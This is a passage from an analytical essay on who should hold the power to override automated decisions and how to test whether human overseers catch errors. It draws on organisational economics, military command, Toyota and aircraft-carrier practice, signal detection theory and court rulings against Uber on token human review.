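An overseer could use a similar summary. The override threshold, C / (L + C), depends on costs that may fall on people the overseer never meets, while someone close to the case can often best judge the probability of an error. The organisation can work out the costs and give officials a single figure, for example by telling them to stop a payment decision if they put the chance of an error above 9 per cent. Buyers and sellers keep a price up to date, but the organisation has to assign someone to update a threshold.

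Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, centre their analysis on how hard knowledge is to transfer, calling it "specific" if transfer is hard and "general" if it is easy. Knowledge counts as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so emailing a manual to an overseer may transfer nothing.

Before an accident, nobody knows which fact will matter, so people have to pass it on along with many others that nobody will use. The missing fact looks easy to pass on only in hindsight. If a shift produces 400 facts that seem about equally important, and each takes half a minute to report, the handover lasts 200 minutes. This excuses some failures to communicate, but hardly the one on Piper Alpha, where anyone could have seen in advance that a missing safety valve mattered.

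### The trade-off as a curve

In a firm, the right to make a decision can belong to anyone from the chief executive to the most junior employee. Jensen and Meckling compare how two costs change as that right moves down the hierarchy. The cost of poor information, which includes the effort of gathering facts and the bad decisions people make without them, falls until the right reaches whoever has the relevant knowledge. The cost of inconsistent aims rises because employees have interests of their own. This cost includes the expense of supervising and rewarding them and the harm that supervision fails to prevent.

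If d is the distance from the top, I(d) the cost of poor information and A(d) the cost of inconsistent aims, the total I(d) + A(d) is lowest where

−I′(d) = A′(d)

At that point, moving the decision slightly further down would save as much through better information as it would lose through conflicting aims. The table uses invented costs for a benefits agency deciding who should hold a veto.

| Who holds the veto | Poor information | Inconsistent aims | Total | Total if case facts are cheap to send up | Total if training halves the cost of inconsistent aims |
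|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Regional office | 60 | 5 | 65 | 33 | 62.5 |
| Local manager | 35 | 15 | 50 | 37 | 42.5 |
| Team leader | 20 | 35 | 55 | 53 | 37.5 |
| Case official | 15 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 47.5 |

At first, the local manager is the best person to hold the authority to override. If case facts become easier to pass on, the regional office should hold it instead, and if training improves, the team leader should. Even when the best person holds the authority, some decisions will be wrong because that person doesn't know enough, and others because of conflicting aims.

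Information technology can therefore favour either centralisation or delegation. Jensen and Meckling cite Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used detailed, timely data from its shops to direct them hour by hour. The retailer J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who knew local tastes and could then do more of the buying themselves. Growth tends to favour delegation if the costs of head office's ignorance rise faster than the costs of conflicting aims. Regulation favours centralisation because the people who deal with the regulator usually work at headquarters.

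Jensen and Meckling separate the right to propose and carry out a decision from the right to approve or veto it and monitor the results, and say that the same curve applies to both. An agency can leave a risk model where it is and move only the power to override it. But the curve is a way of thinking about the problem, and they do not measure either cost. They also trace conflicting aims to self-interest, although a loyal official may misunderstand what the agency wants.

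### Observers who report directly

In an army, a report normally passes through several headquarters on its way to the commander. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, warns that each one delays and distorts it. If each of four headquarters takes 15 minutes and omits a given detail one time in ten, the detail has a 66 per cent chance of reaching the commander, and it arrives an hour late. The commander also loses the eyewitness's sense of how uncertain the observation was, which is especially dangerous when an impressive display makes the information look reliable.

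The military historian Martin van Creveld used the term "directed telescope" for one remedy, in which a commander sends trusted observers to look at something specific and report directly back. Their reports add to the regular ones and provide a check on them.

*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) describes how several commanders had knowledge brought to them. Napoleon found that his subordinates' reports lacked detail, were sometimes biased and often left out morale, so he sent aides to see for themselves. He told one aide to describe an entire corps, including its hospitals and the rumours going round. In the Second World War, a British regiment known as Phantom placed patrols with front-line units and radioed news to higher headquarters, usually within half an hour of the event. Its officers had to send facts without their own conclusions and name the source of each message.

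Field Marshal Montgomery relied on six to eight young officers, all with combat experience, who visited the front and reported to him in person every day. He questioned them closely about what they had seen, such as how far forward the patrols really were and how much ammunition was left.

An observer like this knows the state of a unit that day but may not know why its commander has halted, or what the neighbouring units are about to do. To pick out what matters, the observer needs military experience and a good understanding of the superior's plans. Napoleon expected his aides to know his way of fighting well enough to answer questions on his behalf.

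Units often resented being observed. One American commander greeted his Phantom officer with "What the hell are you doing here?" General Patton's observers eased suspicion by letting a senior officer in the unit approve each message before they sent it, which must also have given the unit a chance to soften bad news. Eisenhower valued the American version of the system but warned that careless use could make it "a most objectionable thing" and damage relations between commanders.

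Griffin chose examples based on the sources available at a US Army college, and many involve famous and successful generals. These examples show that the method is workable, but not how much it contributed to anyone's success.

### Orders that leave the method open

Whereas observers give a commander more information, mission command reduces the information a commander needs by letting subordinates decide how to achieve a stated purpose. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 (which the manual misdates to 1809). The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff and could respond sooner. The approach entered German drill regulations in 1888.

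Under this approach, the commander sets a goal and a time limit and provides the resources. Subordinates choose the method, and may depart from earlier instructions if the situation has changed. Suppose a company has orders to secure a bridge by noon so that a supply column can cross the river, and finds the bridge destroyed. A captain who knows the purpose of the order can look for a ford, while one who knows only the order may stay to guard the ruined bridge. The captain still needs to communicate with the rest of the force, because another company may already have found a crossing.

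The doctrine has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They are demanding because officers who decide alone need the training to decide well, and if a superior punishes every honest mistake, subordinates will soon ask permission for everything.

The Army has had trouble putting this into practice. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders said mandatory training took away junior leaders' chances to lead.

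Better communications can also weaken delegation. Abel argues in *Controlling C3* that an officer acts less boldly knowing that the commander in chief can countermand the order from 6,000 miles away. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's promise not to interfere is believable because the superior is overloaded. A live video link makes that promise less believable. Yet a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff points out that an enemy may attack the technology commanders use for control, so a force that relies on distant approval must be able to act without it.

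Giving authority to people on the spot is dangerous when they don't also get the information they need from elsewhere. In 2003, the isolated Patriot battery was allowed to fire in self-defence but had no adequate picture of what other units could see.

### Stopping a production line or a flight deck

Some workplaces give junior staff only the much narrower power to stop work. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which alerts the team leader with a light and a sound. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the team leader hasn't solved the problem by then, that section of the line stops.

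The worker knows that a bolt won't tighten but may not know whether the problem is the bolt, the tool or a whole delivery of parts. Standard methods for each task make it easy to notice when something is abnormal, and the team leader brings wider knowledge within seconds. The worker also has to trust that pulling the cord will bring help and not a reprimand.

The short delay makes it sensible to act on weak suspicions. If a missed defect costs 10 and a needless stop costs 1, the threshold for a worker who stops the line directly is again 9 per cent. If the team leader clears nine out of ten needless pulls before the line stops, a needless pull costs only about 0.1 on average, apart from the team leader's time, and the threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

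The flight deck of an aircraft carrier is more dangerous, and the navy is much more hierarchical. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in 1987 that on the US carriers they studied, even the lowest-ranking person on deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior. Officers might later review or criticise the decision, but they did not punish people for being wrong.

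Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation. Only he had known the tool was missing, and reporting it meant admitting his own mistake, so a policy of punishing errors would probably have stopped him from telling anyone.

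A deckhand doesn't know how much fuel each returning aircraft has, but a halt is still fairly safe because officers who do know can send the aircraft round again, refuel them in the air or divert them, and crews practise this constantly. A halt would be much riskier if the aircraft were far from land and low on fuel. The researchers chose carriers because they ran hazardous operations with few accidents. They had no matching group of carriers without this rule, so their work can't establish how many accidents the rule prevented.

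### The case against local vetoes

Needless stops become a problem when many people have the power to stop a system. If each of 50 employees wrongly halts a system on 1 per cent of days, somebody will do so on about 39 per cent of days. Toyota limits the disruption by stopping one section at a time and sending help quickly. A hospital that stopped its only scanner that often would harm patients.

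Local vetoes also lead to inconsistent decisions. If one official overrides a benefits model whenever a parent sounds sincere and another insists on documents, two families with the same claim get different results. An official may also favour acquaintances or avoid difficult people, which creates what Jensen and Meckling describe as the costs of inconsistent aims. Central decisions are easier to compare and appeal, but they can be consistently wrong, as when the Dutch model applied its nationality parameter to every applicant.

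The most serious objection is that a stop can be right locally and harmful elsewhere. Electricity grids have relays that automatically disconnect a power line when their measurements suggest a fault. During the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected overloaded lines, the current shifted to other lines, and more relays disconnected those. Each relay acted on conditions at its own line, and together they helped spread the failure. A person who sees only local conditions could cause the same harm.

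These objections are weaker against a veto that only pauses a decision. A benefits official might suspend a payment cut for two days and record the reason, and a central reviewer must then decide. The reviewer can compare cases and notice an official who suspends everything. This arrangement is useful only when a pause does little harm.

### Choosing for an automated system

An agency deciding who should be able to override its software can start by identifying the facts that would reveal a mistake. If it can list those facts in advance and fit them on a form, it should usually send them to the person who already holds the veto. Little is lost in passing on a birth certificate or the number of scans that reached a diagnostic tool. If the revealing fact is something a person notices without looking for it, such as a parent's confusion over a question, the agency should move the veto closer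 to the person who meets the parent.

The choice also depends on how often cases arise. Suppose a model flags 100 cases a day and a local official needs 15 minutes to write up each one for head office. The write-ups take 25 hours a day in total. Training 200 local officials for two days so that they can decide for themselves takes 3,200 hours, or as long as 128 working days of write-ups. Local vetoes therefore save time after about six months, provided the officials stay in their jobs and decide as well as head office would. If the system flagged only two cases a week, the training would not be worth the time.

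The officials also need what the centre knows about the model's data and error rates. Giving them the veto without this information would again leave authority with people who lack the knowledge to use it, this time at a lower level.

A manager who keeps the power to suspend the whole system can use a directed telescope. Two investigators might visit 20 families a week, half of whom the model had not flagged, and report directly to the manager. Like Phantom's officers, they would record what they saw and where each fact came from. From a thousand visits a year, the manager would learn a good deal about errors that never appear in the model's own data. The visits would come too late to correct most individual decisions, so they could only supplement a local veto.

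### When neither can happen in time

An override works only if people can detect the problem, report it, decide what to do, and make the intervention take effect before the harm is done. When these steps take too long, moving the veto to someone else may not save enough time. *Command and Control Theory* quotes Van Creveld, who held that an organisation short of information can only process more of it or redesign the task to need less.

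The organisation can set limits in advance, while people have time to think. If an AI agent can make 20 payments of $50 a minute and its overseer needs ten minutes to notice a problem and respond, the agent can spend $10,000 before anyone stops it. A $1,000 cap would limit the loss to a tenth of that. Whoever sets the cap must know what normal work costs, and a fixed cap will sometimes block an unusual but correct payment. US stock exchanges accept a similar drawback when they pause trading after the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, even if the fall is justified.

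The system can also put itself into a safe state. Toyota's practice of stopping the line grew out of an automatic loom that Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company, completed in 1924. The loom stopped when a thread broke, so nobody had to watch it for that fault. A system that stops itself needs a sensor that detects the problem reliably and a stopped state that is safe. One driverless vehicle that pulls over when it loses its radio link may cause little trouble, but a hundred that stop when a mobile network fails could block ambulances.

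Slower operation gives the overseer more time. If a remote overseer needs eight seconds to understand a scene, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 111 metres before the overseer can decide. At 10 kilometres an hour, it covers 22 metres. Driving that slowly may be acceptable in a car park, but it would be hazardous on a motorway.

If none of these measures is enough, the organisation should assume the override adds nothing and decide whether the system is good enough to run unsupervised. Suppose the system brings 1 unit of benefit per decision and is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If each error does 10 units of harm, the average net benefit is 0.8 units per decision. If each error does 100 units of harm, the average net loss is 1 unit per decision, and the organisation should not deploy the system. Whether a system is good enough can change with the circumstances, as it did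 with Patriot's automatic mode.

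## Testing whether an overseer knows enough

An organisation that doubts whether its overseers add anything can test them. The easiest test is to check whether they receive the information they need. An auditor can then question them during a simulation, plant known errors among their cases, and finally compare their overrides with what turned out to be true.

### Whether the information arrives in time

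The auditor starts with the list of facts the job requires and a few dozen past cases. For each fact in each case, the auditor records when it first existed, when it reached the overseer and when the decision took effect. A fact that arrived too late to consider counts as missing. If each of six facts arrives on time in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six arrive on time in only 53 per cent.

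The auditor can also send a dummy fact through the system. If someone had entered a test remark in the tool that held the 2019 note about the school at Minab, then looked for it in the targeting database, they would have found that the tool and the database were not connected.

This test works well for proving that an overseer lacked information. An official who never received the nursery's invoice can't have compared it with the application. But a record that the official opened the invoice doesn't prove that the official read it.

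### Freezing a simulation

In 1988, Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure what people have in mind as they work. People do their job in a simulator. At a moment they can't predict, the simulation freezes, the screens go blank and they answer quick questions about the situation. The simulator has recorded the true state, so an analyst can mark each answer right or wrong. The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis and cover perception, comprehension and projection.

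An analyst testing an air defence crew like the Gettysburg's might ask which friendly aircraft are still flying, how strongly a missing IFF reply suggests a hostile aircraft that night, and where a given track will be in a minute. If the crew wrongly answered that every aircraft had landed and IFF was working, the analyst would discover both errors before anyone fired a real missile.

Analysts need to allow for guessing. Suppose 69 per cent of people answer a yes/no question correctly. If those who don't know the answer guess at random, about half of them will be right, so about 38 per cent of all the people asked know the answer.

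SAGAT avoids the circular reasoning that critics find in accident reports, because it measures awareness separately from the decision that follows. Endsley's own experiments found that the freezes did not measurably affect how well people did the task. But blanking the screens makes SAGAT partly a memory test, and an operator who can look up an aircraft's height in two seconds may have no need to remember it. Another method leaves the screens on and times the answers, though the questions may draw the operator's attention to things they would otherwise have missed.

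People in a simulation expect something to go wrong. Even a perfect score doesn't show that someone would make the right decision, because an official can know that an income figure is two years old and still approve the payment cut based on it.

### Planting known errors

An auditor can test whether overseers catch mistakes by taking cases with a known correct outcome, making some of the automated decisions wrong, and mixing the cases into ordinary work. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. If an official in a benefits office missed a planted error, someone would have to reverse it before it affected a family.

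The auditor also has to count how many correct decisions the overseer overrides. Anthropic's study of approval prompts did not include this count, so nobody can tell whether the few people who refused a dangerous command could tell it was dangerous or were just cautious.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 cases. The auditor has planted errors in 50 and confirmed that the other 950 are right. The overseer catches 30 of the errors and overrides 95 of the correct decisions, so the hit rate is 30/50 = 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 95/950 = 0.1. With L = 10 and C = 1, the formula for the gain from overriding gives the following results per decision:

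- If the system is really wrong 2 per cent of the time: 0.02 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.98 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.022
- If it is really wrong 1 per cent of the time: 0.01 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.99 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.039

The same overseer who improves one system will make a more accurate one worse if its real error rate is below about 1.6 per cent. For a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an auditor who mistakenly used the test's error rate of 5 per cent would calculate a gain of 0.205, more than nine times the true figure.

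### The ability to tell and the readiness to act

An overseer may miss an error because the case looks fine, or may suspect an error but hesitate to override the decision. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to distinguish these two failures. In this theory, sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is the readiness to treat an output as wrong.

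In the standard model, each case leaves the overseer with some level of suspicion. For right decisions, suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong decisions it follows a curve of the same shape centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), so a larger d′ means that the overseer can tell them apart more easily. The overseer overrides whenever suspicion passes a cutoff. Sensitivity is then

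d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. For the overseer in the example, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. The cutoff is 1.28. If the overseer keeps the same sensitivity but moves the cutoff, the results change as follows.

| Cutoff for overriding | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gain if 2% of decisions are wrong | Gain if 1% are wrong |
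|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.079 | −0.162 |
| 1.28 (as tested) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.022 | −0.039 |
| 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| 2.26 | 0.23 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.012 |

The overseer could double the gain at an error rate of 2 per cent, and turn the loss at 1 per cent into a small gain, by overriding less readily. This would require no new knowledge of the cases. An employer who rewarded the highest hit rate would encourage the behaviour in the top row, which does the most harm.

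An employer can change the cutoff by telling overseers the real error rate, or by changing what happens to them after a mistaken override. Improving sensitivity usually requires better information, more time or more training. An employer who doesn't distinguish cutoff from sensitivity may pay for a course when overseers already recognise the errors but fear a reprimand for acting on them.

Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to test because people may disagree about which outputs are unfair, leaving the auditor with no agreed errors to plant. The model also assumes bell curves of equal width, which the auditor can't check with a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. If overseers rated their suspicion from 1 to 6, the auditor would get several pairs of rates from one test.

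### How far to trust a result from 50 errors

Catching 30 errors out of 50 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.72 for the true hit rate and about 1.2 to 1.9 for d′. If the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the gain could be anything from −0.006 to 0.046 per decision, even if the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1, so the test has not established that this overseer does more good than harm. If the overseer caught the same share of 200 planted errors, the interval for the hit rate would be about 0.53 to 0.67, and even the lower figure would give a small gain.

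The supposedly correct decisions need checking too. If 19 of the 950 were wrong and the overseer caught 60 per cent of those, about 11 of the 95 apparent false alarms would be successful overrides.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Auditors plant mistakes they can think of, such as an impossible date of birth, while a real system may produce mistakes that look plausible. If the overseer caught only 40 per cent of real errors, the gain of 0.022 would become a loss of 0.018. Planting past errors from the same system reduces this problem.

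Test cases may be harder than real ones. The child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County improved on wrong scores partly because they had heard the caller. A test that gave them only files and scores would have withheld their best evidence and underrated them.

People also search differently when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for objects in artificial images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that when targets were rare, people mostly became less ready to report one and did not get much worse at recognising one. A test with many errors may therefore overstate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in ordinary work. An auditor could reduce the effect by planting five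 errors a day among 1,000 real cases, over ten working days to reach 50.

### Comparing overrides with later outcomes

The last test uses real errors. The auditor waits until the truth about each overridden case is known, then counts how many overrides were right. That count is enough to calculate the net gain from the overrides, because the overseer did not change the other decisions. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the overseer in the example would override 110 of every 1,000 decisions, 12 of them rightly and 98 wrongly. The right overrides gain 120 and the wrong ones lose 98, so the net gain is 22 per 1,000 decisions, which matches the 0.022 per decision calculated from the planted errors.

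A thousand decisions are too few to measure the gain, because chance alone would move the total by about 36 in either direction. After 20,000 decisions the expected gain is 440, give or take about 160, so the auditor could be fairly confident that it was not due to chance.

To find out what the overseer missed, the auditor also has to examine cases without an override. Only about 8 of the 890 would be wrong, so a random sample of 100 would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of containing no errors. An auditor who found none might conclude that the overseer missed nothing.

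An override sometimes prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The auditor can ask independent experts to judge a sample of such cases without seeing either decision, but the experts may be wrong too. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, since a defendant with a 5 per cent chance of absconding may still abscond.

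The number of overrides doesn't show whether an overseer can recognise errors, though managers may be tempted to rely on it because it is much easier to collect than the results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a correct override gains 10 points and a mistaken one loses 1. Two overseers each override 20 decisions. One overrides exactly the wrong ones and gains 200 points. The other picks 20 at random, catches 0.4 errors on average and loses an average of 15.6 points, which is worse than never overriding anything. A low override rate could mean that the system is accurate, that the overseer can't recognise its errors, or that the overseer is afraid to act. A high rate is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many of the overrides were right.

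Participants in the 2025 seminar that Langer and colleagues recorded proposed wider measures, including the system's performance with and without oversight, the time people take to resolve a problem, their mental workload and the cost. The seminar's working group on evaluation also recommended comparing different interfaces. An employer could use such a comparison to learn whether a new screen helps, even if the test's planted errors are somewhat easier to spot than real ones.

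### Who has to show that oversight works

Many policies require oversight but don't require any of these tests. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others demand meaningful human involvement.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, requiring oversight anyway makes it easier to justify a faulty algorithm, because the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

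Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and support its plan for human oversight with evidence. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Green also wants agencies to test oversight beforehand and track overrides once the system is in use.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. But they cite cases where operators did identify a system's errors, and argue that legislators' reliance on oversight makes it more important to establish what effective oversight is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should recognise how much more effective some arrangements are than others. It also warns against scapegoating overseers, since many failures are outside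 their control.

Green's first claim is too general, because some overseers, such as the hotline workers, correct a system's errors. But his proposal is still sound, because overseers vary so much that an agency can't know how good its own are without testing them.

The proposal has practical problems. An office that handles 200 cases a year can't plant 50 errors without overwhelming its real work, so it would have to rely on simulations or share a test with other offices. A test before adoption also can't measure how people will behave after a year of approving nearly everything, so agencies would need to repeat it. They also have an incentive to choose errors that their staff will catch. The proposal may also hold algorithms to an unfairly high standard, because few agencies have ever had to prove that their purely human decisions were accurate.

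Policymakers still rely on human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy, in both a White House framework and state legislation. According to the Ford School (2025), where Green teaches, he repeated his doubts to the Financial Times in February 2025, noting that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

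### How courts and regulators judge token review

Under the GDPR, a person generally has the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule on 4 April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

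Uber said that its software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Under its protocols, they were to consider other facts besides the software's output. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, reports that the court still found three of the deactivations solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

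The fourth driver had a personal interview before the deactivation, and the court accepted that this made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview can also supply independent information, such as a driver's explanation for an odd route. But the court did not need to establish whether the interviewer could recognise a false accusation, so an arrangement could satisfy this legal test and still fail a planted-error test.

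According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown the risk team's work in Kraków to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nor did the court have examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver and then decided whether to make a temporary block permanent. (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts this passage and BDK Advokati's account. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, also reports that the court rejected Uber's defence.)

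The court also ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied and imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, a drivers' union that helped bring the case.

The ruling fits older official guidance that Green quotes. EU guidance says that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and UK guidance warns against people who have merely "rubber-stamped" an output or who agree with the system too often. Like a low override rate, frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the oversight is inadequate.

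In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some decisions that a person formally makes. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. In February 2025 it held in another credit case that people may obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess them. Such an explanation can help someone find evidence to contest a decision, though the second ruling did not concern token review.

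The EDPS (2025) guidance states that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. It says organisations should design oversight around the limits of both the system and the people who work with it, but it doesn't set a minimum hit rate.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked on the case. Its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The finding was therefore not about token review. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber denies that it ever automated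 permanent deactivations, and Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company will appeal.

A 2026 collective claim against Uber extends the dispute to pay and the allocation of rides. The claim, published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, alleges that software makes these decisions without human intervention. If the judges agree, they may not need to decide how much a human reviewer would have had to know.
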